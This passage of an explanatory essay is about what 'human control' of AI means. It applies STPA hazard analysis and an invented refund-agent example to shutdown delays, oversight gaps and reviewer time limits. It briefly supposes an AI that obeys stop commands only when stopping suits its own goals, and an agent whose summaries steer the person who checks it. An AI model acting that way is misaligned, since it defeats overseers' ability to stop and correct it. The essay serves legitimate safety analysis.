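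The committee found that other ISO and IEC documents on AI used "control" differently. One used it for both managing risk and operating equipment, and another for an organisation's ability to restrict risky activities. The committee listed these uses and marked which ones matched its own. These differences are good evidence for Smith's worry that defining a term doesn't remove its other meanings, because they arose among specialists who maintain shared terminology databases.

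It defines an "out of control state" narrowly, as one in which a system is unsafe and cannot receive or execute feasible instructions. An AI agent that follows its instructions and pays every fraudulent claim would not be out of control in this sense.

### Who can command and observe whom

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from a description like Smith's and looks for ways in which the system could cause harm. Safety engineers have used it for years on other kinds of technology. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, explain its four steps:

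1. List the losses that people want to prevent, and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses.
2. Draw the control structure, showing which controllers can command which people or machines and what feedback they receive.
3. Examine how each command could be unsafe. Somebody may fail to give it when it is necessary, give it when it is unnecessary, give it at the wrong time, or keep it in force for too long or too short a time.
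4. Work out why each unsafe command might happen.

The analysis can find a problem even when no component breaks. For example, a supervisor may give the right command through working equipment, but too late. Barrett and colleagues expect timing and duration to cause particular difficulty with AI, because a machine can act much faster than its supervisors. They also consider an AI system whose goals differ from those its designer intended, and which obeys a command to stop only when stopping doesn't interfere with its own goals. They acknowledge that no hazard analysis method can guarantee finding every way control could be lost.

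*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to a hypothetical AI company whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. Its diagram has three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent. The engineer and the agent are also under someone else's control. The company's code is at the bottom.

One command in the diagram lets the safety team shut down a running copy of the agent. The command becomes unsafe if it arrives after the agent has done damage. Carlucci and colleagues trace this to two kinds of delay. In one, the team recognises the danger but has to wait for the company's decision procedure. In the other, the warning exists but is stuck in a queue or gets lost. In both cases, the company could truthfully claim that its staff can shut the agent down.

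They also used a companion method to look for gaps in the safety policies that AI companies publish. Four kinds of action had no named person or team to carry them out:

- maintaining the rules on access;
- assessing catastrophic risks and producing quarterly summaries;
- pausing, restricting or rerouting a system;
- reporting incidents.

The policies also named someone with authority to expand a model's use but nobody with authority to reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues accept that companies may have assigned these jobs without disclosing it.

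The study has other limits. It relies on public documents, so it can't show that any of the hazards occurs at a real company. Other analysts might draw the diagram differently, and the team used language models to suggest some of the scenarios. Its findings are best read as a list of things to check.

### Six hundred refunds a day

In this invented example, an online shop uses an AI agent to handle 600 refund requests a day. At first, one reviewer must approve every decision during a seven-hour shift. Later, the shop lets the agent settle claims of up to £200 by itself, and the reviewer decides only the 5% of claims that are larger.

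The table fills in the elements of Smith's description for both designs. It also adds two that his formula doesn't mention, time and fallback (what happens if someone doesn't act). Smith did write, however, that the basic question about a military system is whether it stays robust when a human or machine element fails.

| Element | Approving everything | Spending limit |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Pay valid claims and refuse invalid ones | The same |
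| Inputs | Order record, customer's message, photographs and earlier claims | The same |
| Process | The agent compares the claim with the shop's policy, then the reviewer checks it | The reviewer checks only claims above £200 |
| Output | A payment or a refusal | The same |
| Agent's authority | To recommend a decision | To decide claims up to £200 and recommend on the rest |
| Reviewer's authority | To approve, refuse or change any decision | To decide claims above £200 and suspend automatic decisions |
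| Time for each claim she reviews | 42 seconds | 14 minutes |
| Fallback if she doesn't act | The claim waits | A large claim waits, but a small one goes ahead |

The reviewer has seven hours for 600 requests, an average of 42 seconds each. In that time she has to open the file, read the message, look at the photographs and record her decision. Any break or difficult case leaves less time for the rest. If ten requests take six minutes each, she has less than 37 seconds for each of the other 590.

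The fallback matters as soon as she slows down. At one minute per claim, she finishes 420 a day and leaves 180. If unanswered claims wait, the backlog reaches 900 after five days. If the shop instead pays unanswered claims at the end of each shift, it pays 180 claims a day that no one has read. Her job title and her powers are the same under either rule.

With the spending limit, 30 claims a day need her approval, so she has 14 minutes for each in a 420-minute day. She can call the customer, ask the courier what happened or compare the photographs with those from earlier claims. This gives her grounds to disagree with the agent, which she seldom had at 42 seconds a claim.

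In exchange, she gives up deciding the other 570 claims. If these average £40, the agent decides claims worth £22,800 a day without her. A customer whose valid £150 claim it rejects has to complain to reach a person. A fraudster who discovers the limit can make four claims of £150 instead of one of £600.

She can recover some of this by sampling. If she spends ten minutes on each large claim, she has two hours left, enough to check 60 small ones for two minutes each. Suppose the agent gets 2% of the small claims wrong, which is about 11 a day. A random sample of 60 has roughly a 70% chance of including at least one of them, assuming she recognises a mistake when she sees it. Most of the 11 will still go through. But if a faulty software update raises the error rate to 10%, her sample will contain about six mistakes, and she will probably realise the same day that something is wrong. Sampling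 therefore works much better for noticing that the agent has got worse than for protecting a particular customer.

In Manheim and Homewood's terms, she controls the large claims and oversees the small ones. Her power to suspend automatic decisions lets her prevent further mistakes once she notices a pattern. STPA's third step is to identify how using that power, or failing to use it, could cause harm. She might not suspend the agent during a wave of fraud, might suspend it because of a false alarm, or might suspend it only after the money has gone. She might also leave it suspended over a weekend, so that honest customers wait for their refunds.

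The software could check the reviewer's work too. Smith points out that some cars monitor whether their drivers are alert, so driver and car supervise each other. The shop's software could notify a manager when she approves twenty claims in a minute.

The shop could describe either design as "under human control". If the reviewer must approve every payment, no money leaves without a person's agreement. With the spending limit, people set the amount, decide the large claims and can stop the agent. But the choice matters to customers, because somebody claiming £150 gets a human decision only if the reviewer must approve every payment, while somebody claiming £2,000 gets a much more careful decision under the spending limit.

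### Does a description solve the problem?

The table doesn't establish whether 42 seconds is enough. The shop could find out more by giving the reviewer a day's claims that include known errors and counting how many she catches. Manheim and Homewood would also require the company to argue, in documents outsiders can review, that its supervision is sufficient for the risk, and not just state that there is a human in the loop. Somebody must still decide how many wrong refunds are acceptable, and Smith's proposal doesn't help with that. He offered it to reduce confusion about what people mean, so this is more a limit of the proposal than a mistake in it.

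Learned systems pose a harder problem, because their designers may not know the goals or processes that Smith wants them to describe. The shop's manager may write "pay valid claims" when training has made the agent favour customers who write fluently. According to ISO/IEC's specification, developers cannot determine all the possible outputs of a deep-learning model in advance. Some of a system's states may therefore never be identified.

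The best reply is that Smith asked for goals and processes only to the extent that a designer determines them. The description should mark anything else about them as unknown and state the limits on the agent's authority. Some limits work whatever the agent's goals or reasoning. For example, the shop can have a separate payment system that rejects any automatic refund above £200.

An agent's influence over the person who checks it is harder to limit. Carlucci and colleagues expect engineers who read an agent's explanation together with its code to confirm what the agent says it did instead of assessing the code independently. They did not test this, but the refund reviewer could easily do the same. If her screen opens with the agent's summary and she has 42 seconds, an agent that can only recommend may in effect decide most claims. A useful description of the control system would therefore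 include what she sees first.

Treaty drafters can object that delegates who spent a night arguing over "negotiate" and "elaborate" are unlikely to agree on an eight-row table for each kind of weapon. One way around this is to follow J3016, which uses "Level 3" as a short label for a role it defines at length. A treaty could likewise use a short phrase in its main text and list in an annex what each state must describe when it reviews a new weapon. States would not have to publish their descriptions, but other states could not easily check the secret ones. The annex would make the treaty easier to write but not easier to agree on, because a government that likes a phrase for its vagueness would probably oppose defining it in an annex.

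A long description can also hide who is responsible. Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 points to check in the published policies alone, and a company could use a list that long to hide that nobody can stop its system. But the same exercise exposed four jobs with no named owner, a gap that is easy to miss in ordinary prose. A good description would put a name or post beside each power and begin with a short statement of who can stop the system, how quickly, and what happens if they don't. Even then, naming the reviewer as responsible for all 600 decisions could make her one of Elish's "moral crumple zones".

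Descriptions also go out of date. If the shop grows and receives 900 claims a day, a reviewer who approves every claim has 28 seconds for each, even though her authority hasn't changed. Carlucci and colleagues describe similar changes at an AI company, where exceptions to the rules accumulate and AI-written code grows faster than the staff who review it. A new model can also make the existing monitoring unsuitable overnight. They recommend that regulators regularly collect figures such as the time between an alert and an intervention, and that companies give the sensitive details only to an auditor.

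### Other ways to deal with the word

Lawmakers and drafters have other options, and the refund example shows what each would achieve.

| Remedy | Main advantage | Main weakness | Effect on the refund example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define "control" by statute | Everyone works from the same text | One definition may not suit every product | The shop would know the rule, but it might fit refunds badly |
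| Replace it with "judgment" | Draws attention to whether a person thinks about the decision | A person can judge well and still be unable to act | Favours 14 minutes over 42 seconds, but doesn't cover the 570 small claims |
| Replace it with "oversight" | Suits sampling and audits | Writers disagree about whether it includes the power to intervene | Could permit sampling without any power to suspend the agent |
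| Keep it as an open standard | Courts can adapt it to new cases | Somebody has to bring those cases | A judge could decide whether 42 seconds was enough |
| Describe the system first | Shows who can do what, and how quickly | Sets no minimum | Reveals the 42 seconds and the 570 unreviewed claims |

A statutory definition works best when it covers one kind of product and assigns specific roles, as Britain's definition of the "user-in-charge" of an automated vehicle does. A single definition of control that suited cars, refund software and missiles would be much harder to write. It would probably have to be so general that courts would supply most of the content, as in US securities law.

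Replacing the word "control" helps only if the new term is narrower, as "dynamic driving task" is because J3016's drafters specified what it includes. "Oversight" is no narrower than "control". Manheim and Homewood cite Cullen and Brennan's 2017 review of research on company boards, which found that some writers use "control", "monitoring" and "oversight" interchangeably. The EU's AI Act counts the ability to stop a system as part of human oversight, whereas Manheim and Homewood would class stopping it as control. "Judgment" doesn't require the ability to intervene later. The major whose weapon killed a farmer had exercised judgment before the launch but could do nothing afterwards.

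An open standard and a description are more useful together than alone. A court that has to decide whether human involvement was "meaningful" needs to know what the reviewer saw, how long she had and what would have happened if she had done nothing. A law could keep the open phrase and require companies to record those facts before using a system. The shop's managers would then have to write down "42 seconds" themselves, and a customer who challenged a refusal could show a judge that figure.

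Military contracts and arms treaties seldom come before a court that could set the minimum, so a description would have less force there. It would still make promises easier to test. If a minister who tells parliament that a weapon is "under human control" also has to state how long the operator has to respond, and what the weapon does if she doesn't, members can question those details.
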